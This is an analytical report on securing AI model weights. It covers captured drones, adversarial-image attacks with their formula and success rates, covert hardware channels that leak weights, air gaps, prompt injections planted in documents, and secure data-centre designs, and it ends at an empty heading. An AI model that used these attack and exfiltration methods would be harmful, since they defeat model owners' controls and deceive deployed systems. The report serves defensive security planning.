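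### Running the captured model

A captor who can read the machine's storage can steal the weights by copying a file. A computer to run them may also be easy to find. Ukrainian military intelligence has reported finding modules based on Nvidia's Jetson, a line of small commercial computers, in the Lancet attack drone, according to UNN's *The GUR confirmed "Lancet" debris during a Russian attack* (2026), and in a cruise missile, according to Censor.NET's *DIU has detected Nvidia Jetson in Russian "Monochrom" missile* (2026). Resellers widely offer the modules for a few hundred dollars.

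The copied model may not be very useful to the adversary as a weapon. For example, an American model that picks out Russian tanks is of little use to Russian gunners looking for American ones. The Russians would gain more by testing their own camouflage on it, which they could do without understanding the weights.

An adversary can also learn from files stored beside the weights. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone crashed in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Ukrainian officials said its Jetson module had no encryption, and they could view the terrain images that kept it on course and code that showed which targets it was trained to attack, such as propane tanks (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*). Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drones in these attacks had cameras but no antennas, and that some failed to detonate and stayed largely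 intact.

New York Times reporters photographed the modules in two recovered drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. The description of the memory's contents comes only from Ukrainian officials. Neither account reports that anyone has run the captured model or built decoys from it.

Another Russian drone, a new version of the Geran-5, landed almost intact in a Ukrainian field in early autumn 2026. UA.News' *Most of the foreign components of the new Russian Gerani-5 were manufactured* (2026) describes a navigation unit that compares the camera's view with reference images in memory from launch to target. Anyone who can read those images may learn the planned route. Recovering the training data from the weights would be harder, but even a recogniser's list of labels shows what its owner is looking for.

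Copying hardware takes much longer than copying files. In December 2011 Iran displayed a nearly intact RQ-170, a US stealth reconnaissance drone. About 14 months later Iranian television broadcast footage that it said came from the drone's memory. In February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that Israeli officials described as a copy of the RQ-170. Nobody has publicly said that the captured drone carried an AI model. If it had, and Iran could read the storage, Iran would have had an exact copy of the model years before it had a copy of the aircraft.

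### Fooling the rest of the fleet

Training lowers a model's error by changing the weights. An attacker can use the same mathematics to raise the error by changing the picture. Let x be a picture, y its correct label and L the error. Someone who holds the weights can calculate the slope of L with respect to every pixel and move each pixel slightly in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

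Here ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel. If ε is small, a person will still see a tank, but the model may label the image a bus. Repeating the calculation in smaller steps makes the attack stronger.

Without the weights, the attacker can't calculate that slope directly. They can make the picture with a different model and hope that it also fools the target, or they can show the target many altered pictures and estimate the slope from its answers. Yinpeng Dong and colleagues tested the first method in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2018), and Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested the second in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018). Both papers used Inception v3, a well-known image classifier, and small changes to ordinary photographs.

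| What the attacker has | Success rate | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| The target's weights | 100% | A few calculations per picture |
| Only the weights of a different model trained on the same photographs | 36–49% | The same |
| As above, but the target's training included deceptive pictures | 8–15% | The same |
| A working target that gives a probability for each label | 99.2% | Typically about 11,550 questions per picture |
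| A working target that gives only its top label | 90% | Typically about 2.7 million questions per picture |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because Dong and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success, while Ilyas and colleagues had to produce a particular one, which is harder. Yanpei Liu and colleagues had earlier found that pictures designed to produce a particular wrong label on one model almost never produced it on another. Capturing the weights therefore lets an enemy cause mistakes more reliably and choose which mistake the model makes.

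The last two rows matter to anyone who plans to rely on encryption, because the captor of a working machine can query its model without ever reading the weights. With each camera frame as a query, 2.7 million queries take 25 hours at 30 frames a second, and a laboratory can keep the machine for years. The captor does, however, need to see the answers, which would be hard with a missile that shows its choice of target only by moving its fins.

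All these attacks altered digital files. An army has to paint or print the pattern on something, and it may not work in bad light or from odd angles. In *Adversarial T-shirt!* (2020), Kaidi Xu and colleagues used the weights of a detector called YOLOv2 to design a printed shirt that hides its wearer from the detector. It worked in 74% of digital tests and 57% of physical ones. A pattern on a vehicle seen from a fast drone might do worse, and no public experiment seems to show how much worse. But the same pattern would work against every drone with those weights, whereas a jammer affects only the drones within its range.

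The captor also has to act quickly. Specialists who dismantle Russian weapons for Ukraine's defence ministry estimate that an effective countermeasure takes four to six months, while Russia can modify the weapons again after two or three, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* (2026). A decoy made for the old weights may work only some of the time against a newly trained model, although a change such as a new engine wouldn't affect it.

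### The EP-3 and emergency destruction

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3E, an aircraft that collects foreign radio and radar signals. The damaged plane landed on the Chinese island of Hainan with 24 people on board. *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (Congressional Research Service, 2001) records that Washington disputed China's right to inspect the plane, but US investigators had to assume that China inspected it anyway. The plane carried secret software on portable computers, though no AI model as far as anyone knows, and the record of what happened to them is unusually detailed.

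The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017) describes the crew's attempt to destroy everything. The plane landed about 40 minutes after the collision, but a crew member said that they started destroying things only when the pilot decided to land, with about 20 minutes left. Only one person on board had ever done an in-flight destruction drill. The fire axe was blunt, so the crew dropped laptops on the floor and stamped on them. They wrecked the screens and controls of the signals equipment but not the most important parts, its tuners and processors. They threw two laptops into the sea and left others behind.

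The cipher equipment fared much better because its designers had assumed that an enemy would eventually capture it, so they made its security depend on keys that normally changed every day. The crew erased the devices' memory and threw out most of the keys. Within 15 hours of the landing, the military had replaced all the keys except a worldwide one for GPS, which took nearly two weeks because it had 250,000 users. The Navy and National Security Agency's report, reproduced in The Intercept's *10th Anniversary Edition EP-3 Damage Assessment* (2017), rates the damage to US encryption as low. It rates the damage to tactical signals intelligence as medium, because the security of that equipment depended on someone destroying it in time.

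A model is more like the signals software than a cipher machine. Changing a key makes the old one useless, but a navy can't change its submarine-sound classifier every day, and the submarines would sound the same even if it did. The investigators counted as one of the losses the disclosure that the United States could detect and locate signals associated with Chinese submarines. A captured classifier could reveal a similar capability before anyone had studied its weights.

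The damage could have been worse. US agencies had seen no resulting change in Chinese communications by July 2001, but that was only three months after the capture.

### How US programmes decide on protection

The US defence department uses the term critical program information (CPI) for the parts of a weapon that give US forces a technical advantage. *Critical Program Information*, a page on the defence-purchasing reference site AcqNotes, lists software algorithms as an example. The weights of a purpose-built recogniser could well qualify as CPI, but an unmodified open-weight model could hardly do so, since the enemy can download it.

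The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5200.39* (2015) requires officials to identify critical program information (CPI) early, reassess it as the weapon develops, and give it equivalent protection across programmes. Equivalent protection is important for AI because the same weights are easy to install on many machines. If a navy runs one sonar classifier in both a guarded shore station and an expendable underwater drone, an enemy will go after the drone.

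*Critical Program Information Risk Assessment*, from DAU, the university that trains the department's purchasing staff, tells officials to judge the risk by combining the consequence of a compromise (roughly, how much harm it would do), the system's exposure (how easily an enemy could get at it) and the threat (who might try). They record the result in an Anti-Tamper Plan. Slides from an NDIA (2023) defence industry conference explain that a programme can rely on vetted staff, guarded buildings and computer security during development. Those measures don't travel with the weapon, so anti-tamper engineering has to replace them.

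The department has had an anti-tamper policy since at least 1999, when it issued a memorandum that the Department of Defense's *DoDD 5200.47E* (2015) later replaced. The aim is to prevent or delay an enemy's exploitation of the technology, and the delay is often the realistic part. Detailed rules for matching the strength of protection to the risk aren't public, but the reasoning is easy to apply:

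- A small drone recognises trucks with a model that its owner retrains every month. Capture is very likely, but the loss soon stops mattering, so a few months' delay is enough.
- An underwater drone carries a submarine-sound classifier that has to stay secret for 45 years. Nobody can promise a delay that long. RAND's experts gave a top-priority state operation a 40–60% chance of penetrating physically protected hardware, and a captor can keep trying. The right degree of protection may be to leave the classifier on shore.

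### Locking the weights

The basic protection is to encrypt the stored weights and keep the key in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. When the machine starts, an operator loads the key, and the computer decrypts the weights into working memory. A captor who finds the machine switched off gets only the encrypted file. Guessing a 256-bit key would mean searching about 10^77 possibilities.

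Encrypting the stored weights doesn't protect them if the machine is still running when the enemy reaches it, because the key and the decrypted weights are both in memory. Cutting the power doesn't erase them immediately. *Lest We Remember* (Halderman et al., 2008) found that ordinary memory chips cooled to about −50°C lost fewer than 1% of their bits after ten minutes without power.

Restarts are another problem, because a drone's computer needs the key again if a brief power fault restarts it in flight. Some drones will be lost to power faults unless the designer keeps a spare key on board, but then anyone who captures the drone also gets the key. Portable computers are easier to protect because a person can type in a passphrase after a restart.

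Giving each drone its own key prevents an enemy from using one captured key to decrypt another drone's storage. But if every drone holds the same weights, the enemy needs to decrypt only one drone's storage to get them.

Secure boot guards against a different attack, in which the captor starts the machine with software that copies out the weights. The processor checks software's digital signature before running it and refuses anything the owner hasn't signed. Mistakes in the first part of the checking code can't be fixed because that code is permanent. In 2018 researchers published such a flaw in Nvidia's Tegra X1, a chip used in the Nintendo Switch console and an early Jetson module. It let someone with physical access bypass secure boot, and Nvidia couldn't repair the chips it had already sold.

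### Tamper sensors and erasure

Tamper sensors detect attempts to open or probe the machine, such as cutting a fine wire mesh around the processor or letting light into a sealed case. They can trigger zeroization, the automatic erasure of secrets. The best secret to erase is the key, which is only 32 bytes long. Overwriting a 2-gigabyte model at 200 megabytes a second takes ten seconds, and copies may survive. Michael Wei and colleagues found in 2011 that the usual methods for erasing individual files didn't work reliably on solid-state drives, which move data around internally and leave old copies behind.

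Sensors need power, and the battery in a crashed drone eventually runs down. A captor can wait until the sensors stop working and then open the case. This works only if a permanent copy of the key is on board, because a key held only in volatile memory is lost when the power runs out.

A more basic difficulty is deciding when to erase. A hard landing, a hot day or a loose cable can look like an attack. Suppose the sensors go off by mistake in one flight out of 1,000, and the enemy captures an intact drone in one flight out of 5,000. Five drones will then lose their models by mistake for every captured drone whose model the erasure protects. After a mistake on the ground, reloading the key takes a few minutes, but a mistake in the air can lead to the loss of the aircraft. An enemy who learns what sets the sensors off might also trigger them on purpose to disable the drone without shooting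 at it.

Commanders have good reason to resent these protections. If loading a key takes 30 seconds, one person needs more than four hours to prepare 500 drones. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2004 that programme managers had trouble with anti-tamper protection partly because it could disrupt their budgets and schedules, especially when they added it late.

The Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia are an extreme case of the same pressure. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the Molniya drones used there as foam and plywood aircraft that began in garage workshops and rely on commercial parts. Nvidia documents secure boot and disk encryption for its Jetson modules, so the builders could probably have locked the model and chose not to. That may have been the right choice for an experimental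 weapon that changes every few months.

Even with good protection, a larger fleet also makes at least one loss more likely. Suppose the enemy captures 1% of drones intact and erasure fails in 5% of those captures. The chance of losing the model is then 0.0005 per drone. By the same formula as for repeated thefts, the chance of losing it at least once is about 22% with 500 drones and 92% with 5,000. Russia plans to build 130,000 large unmanned aircraft a year by 2030, according to CSIS. At close to that scale, an owner should assume that the enemy will get the model and should put nothing in it that has to stay secret for long.

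### Smaller models and mixed fleets

An owner can limit the loss by giving each machine only what its mission needs. The EP-3 carried nearly a month's worth of top-secret keys, whole codebooks and the personal details of intelligence staff who weren't on the plane. Installing a model that recognises every vehicle in the world on a drone looking for trucks on one road would be a similar mistake.

Cutting a model down doesn't remove everything a captor could use. The owner can remove the labels for ships, but the label for trucks has to stay, along with any blind spots the model has about trucks. If the owner makes the small model by compressing a larger one, the captor may also learn how to fool the larger one. Yiren Zhao and colleagues found in *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2018) that pictures made to fool a model still transferred between its compressed and uncompressed versions. To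 keep a secret out of the drone altogether, the owner has to train the small model on data that never included the secret.

Installing different models across the fleet would reduce the share of drones that a single deceptive picture can fool. In tests by Dong and colleagues, pictures made with the weights of Inception v3 fooled that model every time and three other ordinary models 48.8%, 48.0% and 35.6% of the time. As a rough estimate, if a fleet were split equally among the four models, such a picture would fool an average of (100 + 48.8 + 48.0 + 35.6) / 4, or about 58%, of the drones.

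That improvement is useful but takes a lot of work, because the owner has to train, test and maintain four models. It also shrinks as the enemy captures more machines. Dong and colleagues fooled unfamiliar models more often by designing pictures to fool several known models at once, and an enemy with three of the four models could do the same to the fourth. Including deceptive pictures in the training looks more promising, given that the table shows attacks on such models succeeding 8–15% of the time. But those rates are for an attacker who lacks the target's weights, and a model trained this way is easier to fool once its weights have been captured.

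### Leaking weights without a capture

An enemy that can tamper with the chip first may not need to capture the machine. In a laboratory demonstration described in *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels*, Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues (2025) modified a device's wireless hardware so that its normal transmissions also carried a model's weights, a little at a time. A nearby receiver could reassemble the weights while the device kept communicating as usual. They say one reason to steal weights this way is to design deceptive inputs.

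The largest model tested was about 22 megabytes and leaked in just under two hours. At the same rate, a 200-gigabyte language model would take about two years of continuous transmission, so the method threatens small models in vehicles and sensors much more than large ones. The prototype also left out the AI chip and supplied the weights from outside, so it tested the hidden channel more than a complete device.

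The attacker has to be the chip's designer or manufacturer, or have the help of one, and needs a receiver within radio range. That combination is hard to achieve against a well-run military supply chain. But a buyer without the chip's design files is unlikely to find the change, and encrypting the stored weights doesn't prevent the leak, because the chip has to decrypt them to use them. A drone with no radio, like the ones in Zaporizhzhia, can't leak anything this way.

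## How are buildings and networks designed to keep a model in?

A navy that considers its sonar classifier too sensitive for a drone has to keep it in a building on shore. US agencies have decades of experience with secure buildings, and new designs for AI data centers borrow heavily from their rules. But officials wrote those rules for documents, conversations and office computers. A hall of AI chips needs far more power and cooling than office computers do, and it moves so much data internally that nobody can inspect it all.

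### What classified buildings already require

SCIFs follow Intelligence Community Directive 705, whose main requirements Thiergart and colleagues summarise in the draft SL5 standard. The walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken barrier, even where pipes and air ducts pass through, and soundproofing keeps people outside from overhearing. Alarm sensors cover every entrance and the space inside. Guards have 15 minutes to respond to an alarm if the secret material is locked in approved containers, but only five if it isn't. A running server can't be locked in a safe, so the five-minute limit would presumably apply to a model in use.

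TEMPEST is the US government's term for stray signals that reveal what electronic equipment is doing, and for protection against them. Current switching on and off in a circuit gives off weak radio waves and can disturb the power line. According to a declassified National Security Agency history, Bell Laboratories engineers in the Second World War picked up such signals from an army cipher machine about 80 feet away, across a street, and recovered about three quarters of the secret text. The usual countermeasures are metal shielding around the room, filtered power and a ban on wireless devices.

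For machines that hold protected weights, Thiergart and colleagues want shielded racks as well as a shielded room. They specify 100 decibels of attenuation at frequencies from 1 kHz to 10 GHz, where

attenuation in decibels = 10 log₁₀(power inside / power outside)

Shielding that weakens a signal by 100 decibels lets out one ten-billionth of its power. In open space, a signal's power falls with the square of the distance, so a signal that a spy could otherwise read from a kilometre away would be readable only from about a centimetre. A spy is much more likely to recover a key than a model from such signals, because a key may have 256 bits, while a 200-gigabyte file of weights has 1.6 trillion.

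Cables that leave the secure area need protection. In a protected distribution system, they run through hardened pipes with alarms that detect tampering. Ordinary SCIF rules require such a system only for cables that carry unencrypted traffic.

Data moving between networks of different classification goes through a guard, also called a cross-domain solution. The guard checks each message against a set of rules, then passes it, blocks it or sends it to a person for review. This works well for a ship's position report, which has a few numbers in fixed places. A language model's answer is much harder to check, because a harmless-looking paragraph can carry a secret in its wording.

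### The draft SL5 standard as an architecture

Thiergart and colleagues designed a set of nested zones for AI companies. The outer zone is the SL5 network, where staff do all their work on protected models. It has no connection to outside networks, and every machine and office on it is in a SCIF-style room. The weight enclaves are inside this network and contain the only machines that can read protected weights.

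Suppose a researcher wants to study how a model handles a new kind of input. She writes a program at a desk on the outer network, because the draft bans interactive coding inside an enclave. Colleagues test the program and sign it with a cryptographic key, because the enclave's machines only run programs with a valid signature. The program runs inside the enclave, where the weights are kept, and its results come back over a connection whose speed the hardware limits. If the model designs experiments, they run on confined machines outside the enclave.

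In an agency, the same connection would carry analysts' prompts in and the model's answers out. Thiergart and colleagues call the enclaves air-gapped, but an enclave with this connection is less isolated than a machine with no cable.

Each enclave has to fit inside one facility, and no direct network link may join two enclaves. To move out more data than the speed limit allows, staff must carry it on encrypted drives. This is a small burden for an agency that receives a new model twice a year, but a serious one for a company that trains a model across several sites, which normally exchange updates every few seconds. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the sites might exchange updates once a day by courier, but they call the idea speculative and accept that such training may not be feasible.

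The outer network can span several cities, so its traffic passes through cables that the owner can't guard along their whole length. The draft requires at least two encryptors at each end, one after the other and from different suppliers, so that a spy who defeats one still sees only encrypted data.

Relying on a single supplier is dangerous. In 2020 the *Washington Post* revealed that the CIA and German intelligence had secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged cipher machines to more than 120 countries.

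If two encryptors each have a 5% chance of a hidden flaw and the flaws are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. But two brands may use the same chip or software library. If a shared part also has a 1% chance of a flaw, the chance that both fail rises to about 1.2%, nearly five times as high. An owner therefore has to find out which parts are in both encryptors as well as who sells them.

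Most of the architecture adapts existing government practice:

| Part of the draft | Government practice behind it | What the draft adds |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms | SCIF construction and TEMPEST shielding | Shielded racks for machines that process protected models |
| Cables between nearby buildings | Hardened, alarmed pipes for unencrypted traffic | The same pipes for a weight enclave's encrypted traffic |
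| Links between sites | The National Security Agency's "Rule of Two" for commercial encryptors | Little, and agencies can use stronger NSA-certified encryptors |
| Approved code only | An existing control in NIST SP 800-53 | A ban on interactive coding, and signature checks on the small programs that run on AI chips |
| Weight enclaves | Separate compartments and subnetworks | A zone defined by access to the weights, with a hard limit on outgoing data |
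| Incoming data | Malware scans and human review | Screening for text and images designed to manipulate a model |

The new parts are needed mostly because a model has to answer questions all day without its weights leaving, whereas a document can be locked away. An agency with good SCIFs therefore already has much of the building it needs, but probably lacks the enclave.

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues may have changed slightly since March 2026. An apparently unofficial web copy is marked as updated on 4 June 2026, but it is still version 0.1 and doesn't list the changes.

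### RAND's secure inference data center

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published on 4 August 2026, proposes a stricter design, with purpose-built facilities that only run finished models and do no training or research. The facilities are meant to protect the models from the most advanced states. The design keeps the parts of the system strictly separate, connects them with one-way links, and uses mathematical proof to check the rules for passing data between them.

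The one-way links are data diodes. In a typical diode, an optical fibre has a light source at one end and only a light sensor at the other, so data cannot travel backwards, whatever the software does. The sender gets no confirmation that a message arrived, so it has to add enough redundancy for the receiver to repair errors.

A diode that points into a secure area keeps secrets in because nothing can come out through it, while one that points out blocks incoming attacks. An inference facility needs traffic in both directions, because prompts must go in and answers must come out. Diodes can force each message along a fixed path, but they can't detect pieces of the weights in an answer, so the outgoing path still needs checks on content or limits on volume.

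Formal verification means proving mathematically that a component follows its specification for every possible input. Testing can't do this, because even a 100-byte message has more than 10^240 possible values. But formal verification takes a lot of work. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system core with about 8,700 lines of code, took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools, its team reported in 2009. RAND's design therefore calls for minimal, purpose-built features, with formal methods reserved for the components that need the most assurance. A proof also covers only what is in the specification, so it wouldn't rule out a leak through radio emissions if the specification didn't mention them. Nobody can yet prove in this way what a large language model will write.

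Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a set of slides from March, describe what looks like the same project at an earlier stage. Comer works at RAND. They began with the steps an AI data center has to perform, removed every feature they could, and set rules for what remained. In their view, adding controls to a general-purpose data center has "limited upside". The price of their approach is high:

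- **Connectivity:** The facility has no networking in the slides and limited connectivity in the August report. Users have to tolerate delays and interruptions. If an AI agent needs 200 exchanges with outside tools and each takes 30 seconds to get through, they add 100 minutes to the task.
- **Software changes:** The software is fixed. A better model or a repair can't simply arrive as an update, which is awkward when commercial models become outdated within months.
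- **Access:** Few people work on site, and the design restricts what they can bring in. Repairs will therefore be slow.

Hardware faults could be frequent. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. At that rate, a facility with 1,000 chips would have a hardware fault roughly every three days. Faults may be less frequent during inference, which puts a lighter and less tightly linked load on chips than training does, but a state facility would still need plenty of spare machines so that it could leave broken ones in place.

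RAND accepts that these constraints rule out general use and recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Emergency response is a surprising choice if the service is as intermittent as it seems from the slides. The submarine-sound classifier is a much better match because it changes slowly, its outputs are short, and a delay of a minute may not matter to an analyst on shore. The design would be a poor match for an office assistant that thousands of staff use all day.

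### The SL3 framework and the NIST draft

Two other documents from the summer of 2026 are easier to put into practice, but neither would protect a classified model from a foreign state on its own. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) adapts 262 controls from SP 800-53 to protect weights from organised criminals and insiders. RAND expects that an organisation could introduce them in stages over six to 12 months.

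The controls address 31 highly feasible attack vectors. A similar number, 29, had more than a 20% chance of working for criminals and insiders in RAND's 2024 scores, so the framework probably leaves out most methods that only states can use. SL3 is a minimum for a classified network. It may matter more to the company that supplied the model and keeps its own copy of the weights.

The web copy of the SL5 draft lists only 43 controls, compared with 262 for SL3. The draft so far covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and chips, and is meant to build on the existing requirements for IL6.

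*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft known as SP 800-239, compares AI data centers with supercomputers, which NIST has already studied. It divides an AI data center into zones for computing, storage, access and management. The comparison should be useful to the government, since OpenAI's o3 runs on a supercomputer at Los Alamos. But the draft's storage zone may exchange data and even models with outside systems, which a weight enclave is meant to prevent.

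SP 800-239 doesn't apply to national security systems unless officials with authority over those systems expressly approve its use. They could approve it, just as they chose SP 800-53 as the basis for the controls on classified systems. The draft also leaves out the building, its power and cooling systems, the supply chain and the staff, which NIST plans to cover in related work. The law firm Wiley notes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* that other NIST publications have become requirements for federal contractors, so the draft could still influence the companies that supply the government.

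| | Draft SL5 standard | RAND's inference facility | RAND's SL3 framework | NIST's SP 800-239 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended attacker | Top-priority state operations | The most advanced states | Organised criminals and insiders | No single attacker class |
| Work covered | Training, research and inference | Inference only | Any work that uses the weights | Training and inference |
| Form | Partial set of additional controls | A design for a facility | 262 controls | Threat analysis with basic recommendations |
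| Timing | Ready by 2028 or 2029 | RAND says it can be built now | Six to 12 months | Comments closed on 25 September 2026 |

As of October 2026, the two RAND reports and the NIST draft do not seem to have been revised. All three are only a few months old, and NIST has hardly had time to read the comments on its draft.

Commercial standards don't fill the gap either. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) reviewed the most widely used ones and found that they weren't designed for AI training. For example, they don't adequately address checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training in case the machines fail. A thief who takes a late checkpoint has nearly the finished model, so an agency that fine-tunes a model on secret reports would have to guard each saved copy as closely as the final one.

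### What gets across an air gap

An air gap blocks attackers who have no way in except a network. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* still lists digital access to air-gapped networks among the attacks a defender has to consider, and RAND's experts thought a top-priority state operation would usually gain this access. *An Air Gap Doesn’t Remove the Supply Chain*, written by the software security company Sonatype and published by Intelligence Community News, says that isolation controls the route into a network but not what people carry along it. Sonatype makes money from checking software, but the point is sound.

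Removable media have carried malicious software onto isolated networks. In 2008 somebody plugged an infected flash drive into a US military laptop in the Middle East, and the program on it spread through classified and unclassified networks. William Lynn, then the deputy defence secretary, disclosed this in *Foreign Affairs* in 2010. Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, probably also entered the plant's isolated network on removable media.

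Stuxnet had to cross the air gap only once, because its purpose was sabotage. A thief also has to get the weights out, so an air gap protects better against theft than against sabotage.

Frequent deliveries make an air gap weaker over a long secrecy period. Suppose each delivery has a 1 in 10,000 chance of bringing in undetected malicious software. One delivery a week for 45 years is 2,340 deliveries, and the chance of at least one infection is 1 − 0.9999^2,340, or about 21%. With two deliveries a year, the chance is under 1%. This is the best argument for RAND's fixed software, although any flaws in the original software also remain.

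Signed code can be malicious too. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian spies had hidden a back door in updates to SolarWinds' network-management software. Up to 18,000 customers installed the updates, which carried the company's genuine signature. A weight enclave that accepted the supplier's signature as proof of safety would have run them. The SL5 draft calls for the owner to run its own tests before the code is signed, but a careful attacker will try to make malicious code behave normally during a test. An air gap would at least have stopped the back door from contacting its makers.

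Hardware is harder to inspect than software. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), an advocacy report, warns that a national AI project built with today's components could have Chinese back doors deep inside its data centers. It notes that Taiwan manufactures and packages most AI chips, and expects that moving supply chains to the United States would take years. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* relays a warning that China could also delay replacement parts after an attack. Both sources describe what China could do, and neither cites a public case of a planted component leaking a model's weights.

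Thiergart and colleagues want owners to test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. Sampling can reveal a security feature that doesn't work, but it is a poor way to find a few altered chips. If 10 chips in a delivery of 10,000 have been altered and the owner tests 100 at random, the chance of picking an altered chip is only about 10%, and the test might not detect the alteration. US government programmes have access to trusted suppliers for some components, which private companies generally lack, but they have few makers of AI chips to choose from.

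Another target is the baseboard management controller, a small computer on each server that lets administrators restart the machine and update its built-in software remotely. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends putting these controllers on an isolated network with the tightest access rules, because an attacker who controls the management system can spread through a whole cluster. Guo and Tomlinson list the controllers as a separate threat.

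The documents a model reads can also be hostile. The SL5 draft requires staff to hold all outside data in a separate staging area until software has screened it, and to have a person review anything suspicious. An intelligence agency can't restrict its model to trusted sources, since much of the agency's work is reading what adversaries write. A foreign ministry that suspects someone is intercepting its messages could plant prompt injections in them. Thiergart and colleagues don't expect today's detectors to stop a sophisticated attacker.

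All these designs also depend on vetting and supervision, because an air gap does not stop people who already work behind it. A CIA programmer, for example, took the agency's hacking tools from an isolated network.

### What nobody has tested

There seems to be no public record of a facility that meets the whole SL5 draft or follows RAND's inference design, let alone one that a skilled team has tried to steal from. RAND says owners can build its design with proven technology, and diodes and verified software have a long history. But RAND recommends detailed design work and prototypes as the next step, so the combination is still unproven.

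Shielding is one part of the design that still needs work. A metal enclosure is easiest to seal when little has to pass through it, but a rack of modern AI chips can draw more than 100 kilowatts and needs thick power cables and coolant pipes. Thiergart and colleagues haven't decided whether such racks need the full 100 decibels of shielding. They also leave open whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, and what happens to a link when an encryptor fails and, as it should, cuts off all traffic. They think AI data centers may need a new version of the SCIF rules.

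It is also unclear how much of this an agency could add to an existing building. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper, and sometimes the only option. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) explores what can be added later, but for inspectors who enforce an AI treaty and don't trust the data center's owner. An agency securing its own data center would face a similar problem if it suspected that its servers contained hidden transmitters.

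An owner could test an enclave fairly cheaply by putting a dummy file of weights in it, giving a skilled team the access of an ordinary employee, and seeing how much of the file they get out. SP 800-53 already has a control for such exfiltration tests, and the SL5 draft lets each organisation decide how often to run them. If the team succeeded, the owner would know what to fix, but a failure after a month would be only weak evidence that the enclave could stop 1,000 experts working for years.

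## Can a model's size be used to stop it being carried off over a network?

A weight enclave has to let answers out, and someone who controls the machines inside could hide pieces of the weights in those answers. But a large model's weights take up far more space than the text it writes, so an owner can put a hard cap on outgoing data that leaves room for the answers and makes theft very slow. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) explains that if only 10 GB leaves a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB over its network, whatever method they used.

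The time a theft takes is

T = S / (k · f · B)

where S is the size of the weights, B is the cap, f is the share of outgoing traffic that the thief can use, and k is the gain from compression, with k = 1 for none. With a cap of 100 kilobytes per second, the formula gives these times:

| Size of the weights | Share of traffic, f | Compression, k | Time to steal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB | 1 | 1 | 116 days |
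| 1 TB | 1 | 10 | 12 days |
| 1 TB | 0.01 | 1 | 32 years |
| 4 GB | 1 | 1 | 11 hours |

With f = 1, the thief takes over the whole connection, and users would soon notice that they were getting no answers. A thief who hides in 1% of the traffic is harder to spot but needs 32 years. That is longer than the imagery recogniser has to stay secret, but shorter than the submarine-sound classifier does.

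The hardware limit in the draft SL5 standard is meant to work even if nobody detects the theft. Thiergart and colleagues don't specify a number for the limit and leave each owner to calculate it from the model's size and the expected attacker.

At least one developer already limits outgoing traffic to protect its weights. Anthropic disclosed in May 2025 that its systems can block suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. It expected to lower the limits over time until it would be very difficult to get the weights out before being detected. To set the limits, the company also had to work out how data leaves its systems. An Anthropic report from the same month lists these controls among its protections against non-state attackers, so they are weak evidence that bandwidth limits would stop a foreign intelligence service. No developer appears to have published the size of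 its limits.

### How low the cap can go

The lowest practical cap depends on how much text the users need. Suppose 5,000 analysts each receive ten pages (about 30 kilobytes) a day. Together they need 150 megabytes a day, an average of 1.7 kilobytes per second. If the cap allows only that much, stealing 1 TB would take 18 years, even if the thief used all the traffic.

A public service with 100 million such users would send out 3 TB of text a day, enough to equal the size of a 1 TB model every eight hours. Caps on outgoing data therefore suit a classified network much better than a popular chatbot. The advantage shrinks if the agency runs software agents that produce far more text than its analysts could read, unless those agents also work inside the enclave.

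An owner can lower the cap further by sending out less data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's written reasoning from its answers and combining results before they leave the enclave.

Compressing the answers also helps. If the sender and receiver both have the same small language model, the sender only has to transmit what that model fails to predict. Rinberg and colleagues adapted small models to particular subjects and compressed chatbot conversations to about a tenth of their original size, roughly half the size they reached without the adaptation. The owner could then set the cap on outgoing data ten times lower for the same service, which would cancel out a thief's tenfold compression of the weights. But both machines have to calculate exactly the same probabilities, and a tiny numerical difference can garble the rest of a message.

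They also tested a much tighter limit of ten bits per problem, in which a weaker model outside the network asks a stronger one inside it ten yes-or-no questions and only the answers have to leave. Of the problems that the weaker model had failed and the stronger one could solve, the weaker model then solved 23–72% in easier tests and 7–38% in harder ones.

Those figures overstate what ten bits can carry. The weaker model did nearly as well on many of the tests when it answered its own questions. On simple programming problems, for example, it recovered 36% alone and 38% with the stronger model's help. The stronger model could also see the correct answers. And the tests covered mathematics, science and code, where an answer is right or wrong, so they show little about summarising an intelligence report.

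### Small models and small secrets

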